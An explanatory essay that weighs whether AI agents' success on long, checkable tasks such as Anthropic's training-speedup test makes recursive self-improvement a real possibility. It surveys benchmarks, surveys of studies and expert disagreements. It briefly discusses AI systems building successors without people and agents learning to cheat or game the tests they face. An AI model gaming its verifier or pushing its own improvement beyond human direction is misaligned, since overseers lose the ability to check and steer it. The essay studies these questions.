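# Are AI agents reliable enough at long, checkable tasks to make recursive self-improvement a real possibility?

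## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved system is then better at making the next improvement. The idea is about sixty years old and was purely theoretical for most of that time. It has become a practical matter because AI agents, which are language models acting in a loop, now finish software and research tasks that take a skilled person days, at least when someone has set the goal and can check the result. Some researchers infer that recursive self-improvement is a real possibility, or has already begun. Others reply that success on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how agents would do at research where nobody has defined success. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "reliable", "self-improvement" and "real" to mean different things.

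### A long task with a fixed test

*When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a test the company gives to every model it releases. An agent gets the code that trains a small language model and is asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The agent reads the code, changes something, runs and times it, looks at what broke and tries something else. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In June 2026, Anthropic measured an average speedup of about seventy times for its strongest model.

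*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a model with tools and memory that acts and observes in a loop until it reaches some stopping condition. A model that answers once is not an agent under this definition. The software that creates the loop is called the harness. For the speed task, a harness would let the model edit files and run programs, keep notes on what it had already tried, restart it after a crash and stop it when the budget ran out. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a test result always measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

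A clear success criterion is a test, fixed in advance, that says whether or how well someone has done the task. Here it has two parts. Every correctness check must pass, and the score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the agent achieved with all checks passing. Whatever applies the criterion is the verifier, in this case a test suite and a clock. Elsewhere it may be a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a second language model with a marking guide. (Usage varies. Chen and colleagues keep "verifier" for checkers with a guarantee of soundness and call a judging model a judge, while Anthropic's engineers call anything in this role a grader.)

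Clear tasks are harder to write than they look. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic suggests that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt has passed. A task in Terminal-Bench, a collection of technical tasks for agents, would fall short of this if it asked for a script without saying where to save it, but its tests looked in one particular place. A good script could then fail. The verifier also has to check the actual result. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the verifier should look for a reservation in the airline's database.

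The speed task is also a long-horizon task, meaning it has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. The dependence matters as much as the length, because an early edit that breaks the training unnoticed can spoil every later edit built on it. Researchers usually measure length in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by an independent evaluator, defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%.

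### What "reliable" can mean

Is an agent that succeeds in three attempts out of four reliable? It depends on who is asking.

Much writing about agents uses "reliable" to mean only that an agent succeeds more often than not. Anthropic's essay reports how fast the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own" has been growing, and a footnote gives the measure as METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which half of all attempts fail. The 50% mark is a sensible way to compare agents, but it is a much lower standard than people use when they call a car reliable.

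An engineer would more likely take "reliable" to mean succeeding nearly every time. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row is *p* to the power *k*. For the agent above, that is 42% for three attempts and under 6% for ten.

An agent can also be reliable in the sense that it succeeds eventually, provided something catches its failures and it tries again. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For the same agent, that is 98% after three attempts. Even an agent that succeeds only one time in ten has a better than 90% chance after twenty-two. The speed task rewards this kind of reliability because its score counts the fastest passing version, so the agent loses only time by producing broken ones.

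These formulas assume that failure is a matter of luck. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of consistency that can test this assumption. They run each task several times, take its success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. Suppose two agents each have an overall success rate of 75%. The first has a 75% chance of success on every task, and scores 0.25 for consistency. The second always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, and scores 1. Retrying makes the first agent very good but doesn't help the second, which fails because there is something it cannot do. When Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, a composite of consistency, tolerance of changed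 conditions and the ability to predict one's own failures. Those models are older than the strongest systems of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the distinction between accuracy and reliability still holds.

Succeeding eventually also depends on two things outside the agent: a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and failures that waste little time and compute. Judging attempts is easy with a test suite and a clock, but without a verifier, ten attempts at a research question produce ten answers and no way to choose among them. An agent can ruin a small training script fifty times in an afternoon, but no company can throw away ten full-scale training runs to get one that works.

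### From Good's argument to present use

The argument for recursive self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Both the argument and the forecast appear in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

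Good's forecast was wrong, but that does not refute his argument. The argument depends heavily on the word "all" in his definition, which let him infer that the machine would be skilled at designing machines. Today's agents are very good at some parts of designing AI and noticeably worse at others, so their skill has to be measured and can't be inferred from a definition. Good's argument also leaves out how much work each further step would take. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, allows that the process might fizzle out fairly quickly, or that the resources needed to keep it going might grow explosively.

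Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and asks what the "self" in it is. The phrase suggests a program rewriting its own code, but many current authors use it more loosely. Genewein and colleagues use "self" to mean only that the process refers back to itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an improvement loop that can run through a whole research setup of agents, people, automated tests and computers, so the "self" in this usage can be as large as a company.

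In "recursive self-improvement", "recursive" is the more demanding requirement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three levels that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. At the first, a program changes its own code without getting better, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. At the second, it improves within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. At the third, it gets better at improving itself, and only this level of improvement could in principle continue without limit.

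*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets two conditions for recursive self-improvement. First, the old system must have contributed to the new one, so that changing some part of the old system would have changed how the new one came about. Second, the new system must be able to make a *comparable further* improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources. It is easy to claim the second condition is met when it isn't. Suppose last year's agent took a day to make the training code ten times faster, and this year's agent can make the same improvement in a minute. That shows that the old improvement has become easier to make. Recursion would require this year's agent to make the improved code another ten times faster in less than a day, and its own successor to do the same again.

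Some authors also require the system to improve the verifier. The blog essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term for systems that strengthen the test they face without learning to cheat it, and finds no public system that does so. Chen and colleagues similarly separate "bounded self-refinement", which works against a fixed external test, from an open-ended kind in which the system also changes what counts as better. Under that definition, no result on the speed task, however large, could count as recursive self-improvement. The difficulty they point to is real, since choosing a good test is a large part of research. But their definition oddly excludes a system that doubled its own rate of improvement every month against goals that people kept setting. It seems clearer to treat the choice of goals as a separate ability and ask whether improvement can compound without it.

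### Who improves what

Claims about AI improving AI cover at least four situations, and they differ enormously in how much people still do.

In the speed task, the agent improves an outside program and is itself unchanged when the run ends. Sometimes that program is part of the software used to produce the next model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which generates variants of a program and keeps those that score highest on an automatic test, made one piece of the code that trains the company's Gemini models 23% faster. This is a weak form of AI improving AI, because faster code saves money on the next model but makes it a better researcher only if someone spends the savings on that goal.

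An agent can also change itself, either by rewriting its harness or by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing the harness is easier because its instructions, tools and stored notes are ordinary text and code. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that software researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" even for loops that improve only the harness and leave the model unchanged. Changing the weights usually means the model generates its own training data or its own marks, and the gain then depends on how good those marks are.

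A third situation is a laboratory whose human staff use AI agents to speed up their work. Here the organisation improves, and the usual measure is uplift, the factor by which AI help raises its output. People still choose the problems and judge the results. Chen and colleagues group such arrangements by who validates the improvement, which may be a person who reviews each change, a person who audits what an automatic test has passed, or nobody. Nearly all the work in the 1,250 papers they cover falls into the second group. They also warn that outsiders know only what the leading companies choose to publish about their practice.

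Finally, an AI system might design and build its successor unaided. Anthropic's essay uses "recursive self-improvement" only for this case, and says "We are not there yet". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that anyone who claims a system can do this unaided should specify how much people still do, and where, although the system may still rely on human power stations and chip factories.

Self-improvement can be recursive even if people still take part in all of the work. It is recursive if the uplift agents give a laboratory this year helps to produce agents that give a larger uplift next year. If agents make the laboratory four times as fast but that uplift stays constant, the process is not recursive.

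### What "non-speculative" can mean

A claim is speculative when it outruns the evidence, and how far this one does so depends on which claim it is.

The most modest reading is that direct evidence exists for parts of the process. The speed task provides some, since making training code faster is real work in AI development. *AI4AI Survey* (2026), which draws on hundreds of studies, finds that agents are increasingly strong at planning, coding, experiments and repair. It also finds that being good at the parts rarely produces reliable improvement from start to finish, which it calls the composition gap. Evidence that agents can do each part separately would therefore not be enough to show that they can do the whole process.

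On another reading, recursive self-improvement is already partly under way. Genewein and colleagues say that weak loops that include people are "arguably already at play", and their examples include automated searches for better network designs and AI-assisted chip design. Some of these are older than language-model agents, so this reading seems rather easy to satisfy. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) gives a more current example, arguing that a crude form is already happening because agents now help build the practice tasks that companies use to train the next agents.

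The boldest reading is that a self-sustaining process is near. The headline of ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026) reported that leading laboratories say so. Evidence about parts of the process supports this forecast only if agents will also acquire the judgment that people now supply, and if improvements will not become harder to find faster than agents become better at finding them. Anthropic's essay is more cautious than the headline. It describes the most likely future as one in which efficiency gains compound while people continue to set the direction.

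Keeping the readings separate removes some apparent contradictions. On 17 November 2026, Salvaggio and invertedpassion both published responses to the same METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Salvaggio called recursive self-improvement a "speculative concept", while invertedpassion said that a crude form of it had begun. They interpret the report differently, but their claims about self-improvement could both be right. Salvaggio's main objection is that success on automatically checkable problems does not give a system everything it would need to improve exponentially by itself, and the crude form invertedpassion describes still involves many people.

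How reliable agents must be also depends on how one reads the question. One success in many attempts shows that an agent can do some part of the work. Agents that eventually succeed can speed up a laboratory if its staff discard the failures. Without staff to do this, either the agents must almost never fail or the tests must catch the failures that staff would have caught.

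## The case that it is already a real possibility

The argument that recursive self-improvement is a real possibility has four premises:

1. Agents reliably finish long tasks that have a clear success criterion.
2. Most AI research consists of such tasks, or researchers can recast it as such tasks.
3. The resulting AI is better at the same work.
4. The gains outrun diminishing returns and limits on computing power.

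Not everyone who makes the case needs all four premises. Someone who claims only that agents already do parts of AI research needs the first premise and some examples of research tasks with a fixed test. Someone who claims that a crude loop is already running also needs the resulting AI to be better at the work, but the loop can be weak and can fade out after a few rounds. Only the forecast that a self-sustaining process is near needs all four. For that process to run without people, agents would have to be able to do all of the research, not just most of it, because the research they could not do would delay the rest.

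### Long tasks with a test

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it now had an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The longest time-horizon estimates are for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need no new ideas. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) tentatively puts the 50% time horizon for these at between a month and several years, as of March 2026. The agent writes a set of tests and keeps improving its program against them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. The 90% horizon is much shorter, so "reliably" in the first premise has to mean that the agent eventually succeeds, with tests to catch its failures.

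Agents succeed less often on research tasks. OpenAI found that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

### Progress without breakthroughs

People still choose the problems, and one could object that this part matters most. Anthropic replies that "eureka" moments rarely drive progress in AI. Ideas like the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents now do this kind of work well.

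Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, had published a fuller version of the argument a month earlier in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). It adds that a lot of research consists of running existing experiments with different settings. Software can choose which settings to vary, and an early example is neural architecture search, the automated search for better network designs. Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but expects that it could improve itself without them, only more slowly. He thinks today's AI can automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering, but finds it unclear how much of AI research it can automate.

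The argument is right that breakthroughs are rare, but it doesn't show how much they contribute. Clark says that the rare ideas can make AI dramatically more efficient, so a process without them might lose a lot even though they are few. "See what breaks and fix it" also covers many kinds of work. Some failures produce an error message, but others show up as a slightly disappointing result after an expensive training run, and someone has to decide whether the idea or the experiment was at fault.

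Redwood Research finds that little current AI research is clearly both easy to check and possible without new ideas. The tasks that qualify include writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment, building well-specified internal tools, and testing prompts or harnesses against a benchmark that is cheap to run. Building practice environments for training may or may not qualify, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is any good. Most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or the taste to come up with an idea and interpret the results. Redwood expects that AI agents that excelled only at the easy-to-check tasks would speed up research moderately, but that companies would then quickly hit another bottleneck.

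Taken strictly, the second premise looks false of AI research as people do it now. But a weaker version may be enough, because Redwood says that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably. Agents with moderately better taste than they have now might resemble such engineers. People would still have to supply ideas, but agents could do months' worth of human work on large parts of a project.

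### The analogy with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached the same premise by watching AI's effect on mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recounts how models went from unreliably adding four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but draws the opposite lesson, that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do those things.

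Patel then argues that this limitation matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they care how many pairs among *n* dots can lie exactly one unit apart mainly because the answer might lead to new theory. Inventing group theory was worth far more than settling any such question. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains a smarter model or trains one more cheaply, and it can use that recipe without knowing why it works. Working through thousands of arbitrary conjectures would be a poor way to do mathematics, but Patel thinks the equivalent in machine learning would be enormously valuable.

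Even the Transformer may have taken less inspiration to invent than people assume. Patel relays an argument from Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that people could have invented it two years earlier. Before the 2017 paper, many researchers had identified attention, a way for a model to draw on other parts of its input, as a means of training in parallel and carrying information across longer sequences. If Douglas is right, a persistent searcher who knew the related work could have found the design, and current AI does this kind of search well in mathematics. Hindsight makes the discovery look easier than it was, though, because nobody now has to consider the other combinations that seemed just as promising in 2015.

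The analogy is weakest on how hard results are to check. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct without a large experiment, but testing a new training recipe takes a training run, and a recipe that wins on a small model can fail on a large one. In April 2026, agents at Anthropic beat two human researchers on a problem in AI safety, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An agent can try thousands of ideas for a proof, but it would have to choose which ideas to test in full-scale training runs. Choosing well takes research judgment, which the analogy implied agents could do without.

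In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) addresses a related objection from a reader, Cindy Wu, who wrote that most of the work lies in defining a measure that a system cannot game. Patel answers that good measures already exist. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, researchers can measure its error on text they have held back. They could also measure how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has seen only texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Error on held-back text is by far the most convincing of these measures because it gives a number on every training run, while the general relativity test would be a research project in itself.

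Wu's objection was also about data, and Patel has some evidence on this. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because people got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text. Patel infers that machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in any other subject, which makes it a plausible job for agents. It is less clear whether agents can check the work without much time or compute, and Redwood lists collecting and processing data among the doubtful cases.

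### From better agents to faster progress

The way companies train models gives the third premise some support. As Redwood Research points out, when a task has a test that is easy to run, the company can train the next model against it, and the agent can use it to correct itself while it works. So there is good reason to expect each model to do better than the last on checkable research tasks. On Anthropic's speed task, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, by Clark's account. Later models were better at the work, but these scores don't measure how much the earlier models contributed to the improvement, which is what would make it recursive.

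Patel claims more broadly that better learning methods tend to improve everything at once. Researchers built the Transformer for translation, and it also worked well for generating images. Researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and those methods also proved useful in many other fields. The third premise requires only that agents get better at AI research. But if part of that research depends on judgment, judgment has to improve too. Redwood thinks judgment is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skills and doesn't transfer well between fields.

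Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate and compound even if its models never acquired judgment. Setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so if agents do everything else, each researcher can spend most of the day on direction and steer far more work than before. But if direction used to take 5% of a researcher's week and now takes all of it, that researcher can direct at most twenty times as much work. For any further gain, agents would have to accomplish more with each instruction, which they could probably do only by taking over some of the judgment that the argument assumes they lack.

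Anthropic calls this problem Amdahl's law, the principle in computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. The company has already run into it, because agents now write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic also offers a less conservative reading of its evidence, in which models will eventually acquire research taste, just as they became able to explain why a joke is funny.

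In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, looks at how fast a whole company is progressing, which avoids the need to settle how much research is checkable. Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as "dramatic" when capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Cotra, who had no part in that estimate, concludes that the company appears to have crossed the threshold.

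Cotra's reasoning also bears on diminishing returns. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so sustaining a faster pace takes more and more help from AI, unless computing power also grows faster. If a laboratory has sustained such a pace, its AI has become more useful fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, at least so far. Cotra estimates, very uncertainly, that researchers must by now be working about ten times as fast. Further gains could then compound, although Cotra calls the extrapolation from there to superintelligence "naive". Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had already argued that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Cotra applies the idea to a company where something like it may be happening.

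In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, the blogger Linch (2026) uses the same assessment to defend the premise that AI research is mostly checkable. Agents cannot yet run a medium-sized internet business, but they have greatly sped up AI research, so Linch infers that the research must be closer to mathematics than to entrepreneurship. The inference is reasonable, but people at Anthropic were still supplying judgment throughout, so the speed-up could equally come from agents doing the checkable part while people did the rest.

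*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relies on METR for the fourth premise as well. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. The post also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment for the premise that matters most to the extrapolation.

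### Where its supporters differ

Linch calls the present speed-up "recursive self-improvement" and writes that the world is in its "early-to-middle stages". Anthropic uses a stricter definition, and wrote in June that recursive self-improvement had not been reached and was not inevitable. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests a standard somewhere between the two. By that standard, recursive self-improvement has "clearly begun in earnest" when people are increasingly out of the loop and progress is speeding up in a way that should be expected to continue through at least what would once have been many years of progress.

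People also disagree about what comes next. Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the one it considers most likely, people keep setting the direction. In another, AI systems build their own successors. In the third, progress stalls, which could happen because great research judgment doesn't come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, mainly because none of the abilities it measures has yet stopped improving at the usual rate. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below half, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think it likely that year unless companies deliberately slow down.

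Supporters disagreed just as much before METR's assessment. In spring 2026, Clark gave at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028, and Redwood Research gave slightly under 30% for full automation of AI research by the same date. Both were impressed by how well agents did long, checkable tasks. But Clark expected most of the progress to come from engineering, while Redwood thought agents were at least several years from matching the best researchers' judgment about which expensive experiments to run.

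## The case that it is still a conjecture

The forecast that a self-sustaining process is near depends on all four premises, so a critic has to refute only one. Few critics deny that agents finish long tasks that a fixed test can check. Critics instead doubt that such tasks resemble real work, that research consists mostly of them, that doing them makes an AI system better at improving AI, or that the gains would be large enough to overcome the limits on computing power.

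### Tidy tasks and messy work

Benchmark designers pick tasks that a program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the newsletter writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut problems, even within computer science. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark trends imply agents can complete tasks more than thirty times as long as those OpenAI and Google have measured on their own internal work.

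Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives a fuller version of this objection. METR's original paper listed ways in which its tasks were easier than real ones. They involved no other agents and rarely required conserving a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely had serious consequences. METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and on the messier half no model it tested succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin adds that METR overestimated how long its tasks take people. METR timed engineers who were new to the code, and in a small comparison the people who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster. A "five-hour" task might therefore take an hour for the person whose work the agent would be doing.

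Witkin was writing about older models and an older set of tasks. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even if METR had overstated every human time tenfold, agents would reach any given task length only about thirteen months later than the graph implies, assuming the time horizon doubles every four months. Witkin replies that the error is probably uneven. Expertise may save more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case correcting for it would flatten the curve as well as lower it.

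The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, stresses that METR's graph is about 50% success, not 90% or 99%. Supporters can answer that agents may retry, but METR's original tasks rarely punished mistakes, so they gave little evidence about work where one error does serious damage.

A reader told Patel that Patel's account of progress did not match the reader's experience of using AI at work. Patel conceded that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem cannot replace Patel's video editor. But Patel's argument only requires agents to be good at AI research, which would then produce models that are better at everything else. The messiness of ordinary work therefore matters to the argument only if AI research is messy too. Naam's figures are a problem for this reply because they come from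 inside AI companies.

### The part that people still do

Anthropic's single-digit figure for the share of work that goes into setting direction is a poor measure of how much the rest of the work depends on that direction, because a badly chosen problem can waste all the hours that follow.

Models did worse on METR's new judgment tasks than on coding, and Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised. Kapoor had already helped run a more demanding test, which he and his colleagues call a shadow evaluation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for running experiments. The papers' own authors then graded the results.

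The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents went wrong after their first ideas failed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents only added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. A better verifier might not have been enough, because the agents already had a fairly good signal that the work was failing, although a milder one than the experts gave, and still did not find a better approach.

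Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and newer models have overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, which produced it. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that speeding up AI research may not require agents to automate open-ended work completely, which is close to what the more cautious supporters say.

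Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, divide the problem of setting direction into choosing what is worth evaluating and then verifying whether the result is good. Better tests would help only with verification. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly chose its own question and carried it through to a finished paper, but AI reviewers rated the papers low for novelty and generality. Although agents can evidently produce research questions, it is much less clear that they can tell which ones are worth answering.

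### Improvement without recursion

An agent that raises its own benchmark score has gotten better at the benchmark, but not necessarily at making improvements. A second survey called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), emphasizes this distinction. It concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

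Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better "improver", the procedure that proposes changes. Testing that claim requires a swap test, in which researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare the successors they produce. Only 4 of the 26 studies did this. The later improver won in three and had mixed results in the fourth. In one of those three, the original improver added 4.9 points to the system's score and the updated one added 7.2.

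So a few systems have become better at making improvements under controlled conditions, but most researchers who claim this result have not run the test that would show it. Some apparent gains may also come from using more computation. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that, at equal budgets, automatically rewriting an agent's harness does not consistently beat letting the model use more computation on each problem.

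Salvaggio objects to the word "self" because much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from training models on problems with checkable answers, where the signal for improvement came from a test outside the model. Salvaggio compares a fully enclosed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound is only noise. Agents that are all copies of one model would lack the variety that recursion needs, and a current model cannot generate equally good signals for every part of itself.

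The comparison fits less well for agents that run experiments than for agents that only judge one another's work, because a training run returns a result the agents did not make up. But something similar happened in the shadow evaluations, where agents could run experiments. David Africa, one of the researchers, observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". If "self" means a whole company, including the staff who choose the tests, there is plenty of outside input. But then the company is improving itself with AI's help, which is a weaker claim than "recursive self-improvement" suggests.

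### A fixed pool of computing power

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Erdil said they disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that better AI could use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data so much more efficiently that each gain speeds up the next. This would continue for many orders of magnitude before fizzling out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence and gives such a singularity a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

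Computing power matters because adding agents does not add chips. If a laboratory can do a thousand trial training runs a month, replacing a thousand researchers with a million agents leaves that number unchanged. The agents could still speed up research by making each trial use less computing power or by choosing better trials. Anthropic's speed task shows that agents can greatly reduce the computing power that small training runs need. Choosing better trials takes research judgment, so the objection about computing power is stronger if Kapoor and colleagues are right about judgment.

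Ideas may also get harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, agents have to double their research output each time to keep the pace steady. Better agents might manage that, but improvement alone does not guarantee it.

Kokotajlo expects that fully automated research would probably accelerate a great deal, and that faster progress would soon remove present weaknesses such as the need for so much data. This reply assumes that full automation comes first, so it doesn't apply to a process in which people still supply the judgment. Still, Erdil agreed with Kokotajlo that the chance of an intelligence explosion is high enough that society needs a plan for it.

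### Progress without a unit

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is based on a comparison of gains in benchmark scores, according to Salvaggio. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that such comparisons lack a proper unit. A claim about speed needs an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same increase, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

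The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, gets its unit from a formula that models a score as σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below, so they are three units apart. But those distances depend on the choice of curve, and other curves can fit the data just as well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem. The bigger one is that people design benchmarks to separate the latest models, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

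METR's time horizon has a similar problem because, as Lewis points out, it grows roughly exponentially with a model's total score on METR's tasks. The same results can therefore look like steady progress when plotted as scores and explosive growth when plotted as hours. If hours were the true unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it.

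Rankings mostly survive this criticism, so Lewis gives no reason to doubt that models are improving. The criticism also applies equally to claims that AI progress is stalling. It mainly affects claims that progress compounds. A swap test needs only a ranking, because it compares how well two improvers do from the same start. To show that gains are compounding, researchers would have to show that they get *larger* from one round to the next, which requires a unit. They could use the hours of work or amount of computing needed to reach a fixed result. These are real units, but they measure the resources a result takes, not how much it matters.

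### Faster research, with people in charge

A middle view accepts most of these objections but still holds that AI is greatly speeding up research. On this view, agents do more of the work each year, but people lead it, and AI does not sustain its own improvement without them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes this position, distinguishing research assistance from a reliable, sustained and highly autonomous process of improvement. More AI participation does not by itself demonstrate such a process, and improving one component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research.

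METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that this view would predict to succeed. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because the experiment measures hours to a fixed result, it largely avoids Lewis's objection. But it shows only that the newer model helps people more on this task, not whether help from earlier models made the newer one better.

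That causal question distinguishes the middle view from the case for recursion more clearly than whether people are involved. If uplift levels off, or grows only because companies buy more chips, the middle view is right and AI is a very useful research tool.

### Evidence that should change minds

In a reply to Witkin's article, a reader asked critics to write down specific predictions about where METR's trend would and wouldn't generalise. The arguments on both sides imply some such predictions.

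People who doubt that agents can do the research that matters should change their minds if agents begin to pass shadow evaluations regularly, on new questions and with different graders. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with stronger models and more papers. Longer time horizons on checkable tasks should persuade these doubters much less, because they already accept that agents are good at such tasks. Supporters should become less confident if several new generations of models keep improving on checkable tasks but make little progress on open-ended ones.

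As evidence that improvement compounds, Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for repeated swap tests that show growing gains, with the total cost stated. If later improvers usually did no better than earlier ones from the same starting point, supporters would have to give up the claim that the process was recursive, however good the final systems were. Erdil's doubts would be hard to maintain if a laboratory's progress kept accelerating while its computing power stayed roughly flat. Those doubts would gain support if progress slowed whenever the supply of chips stopped growing, even with better agents.

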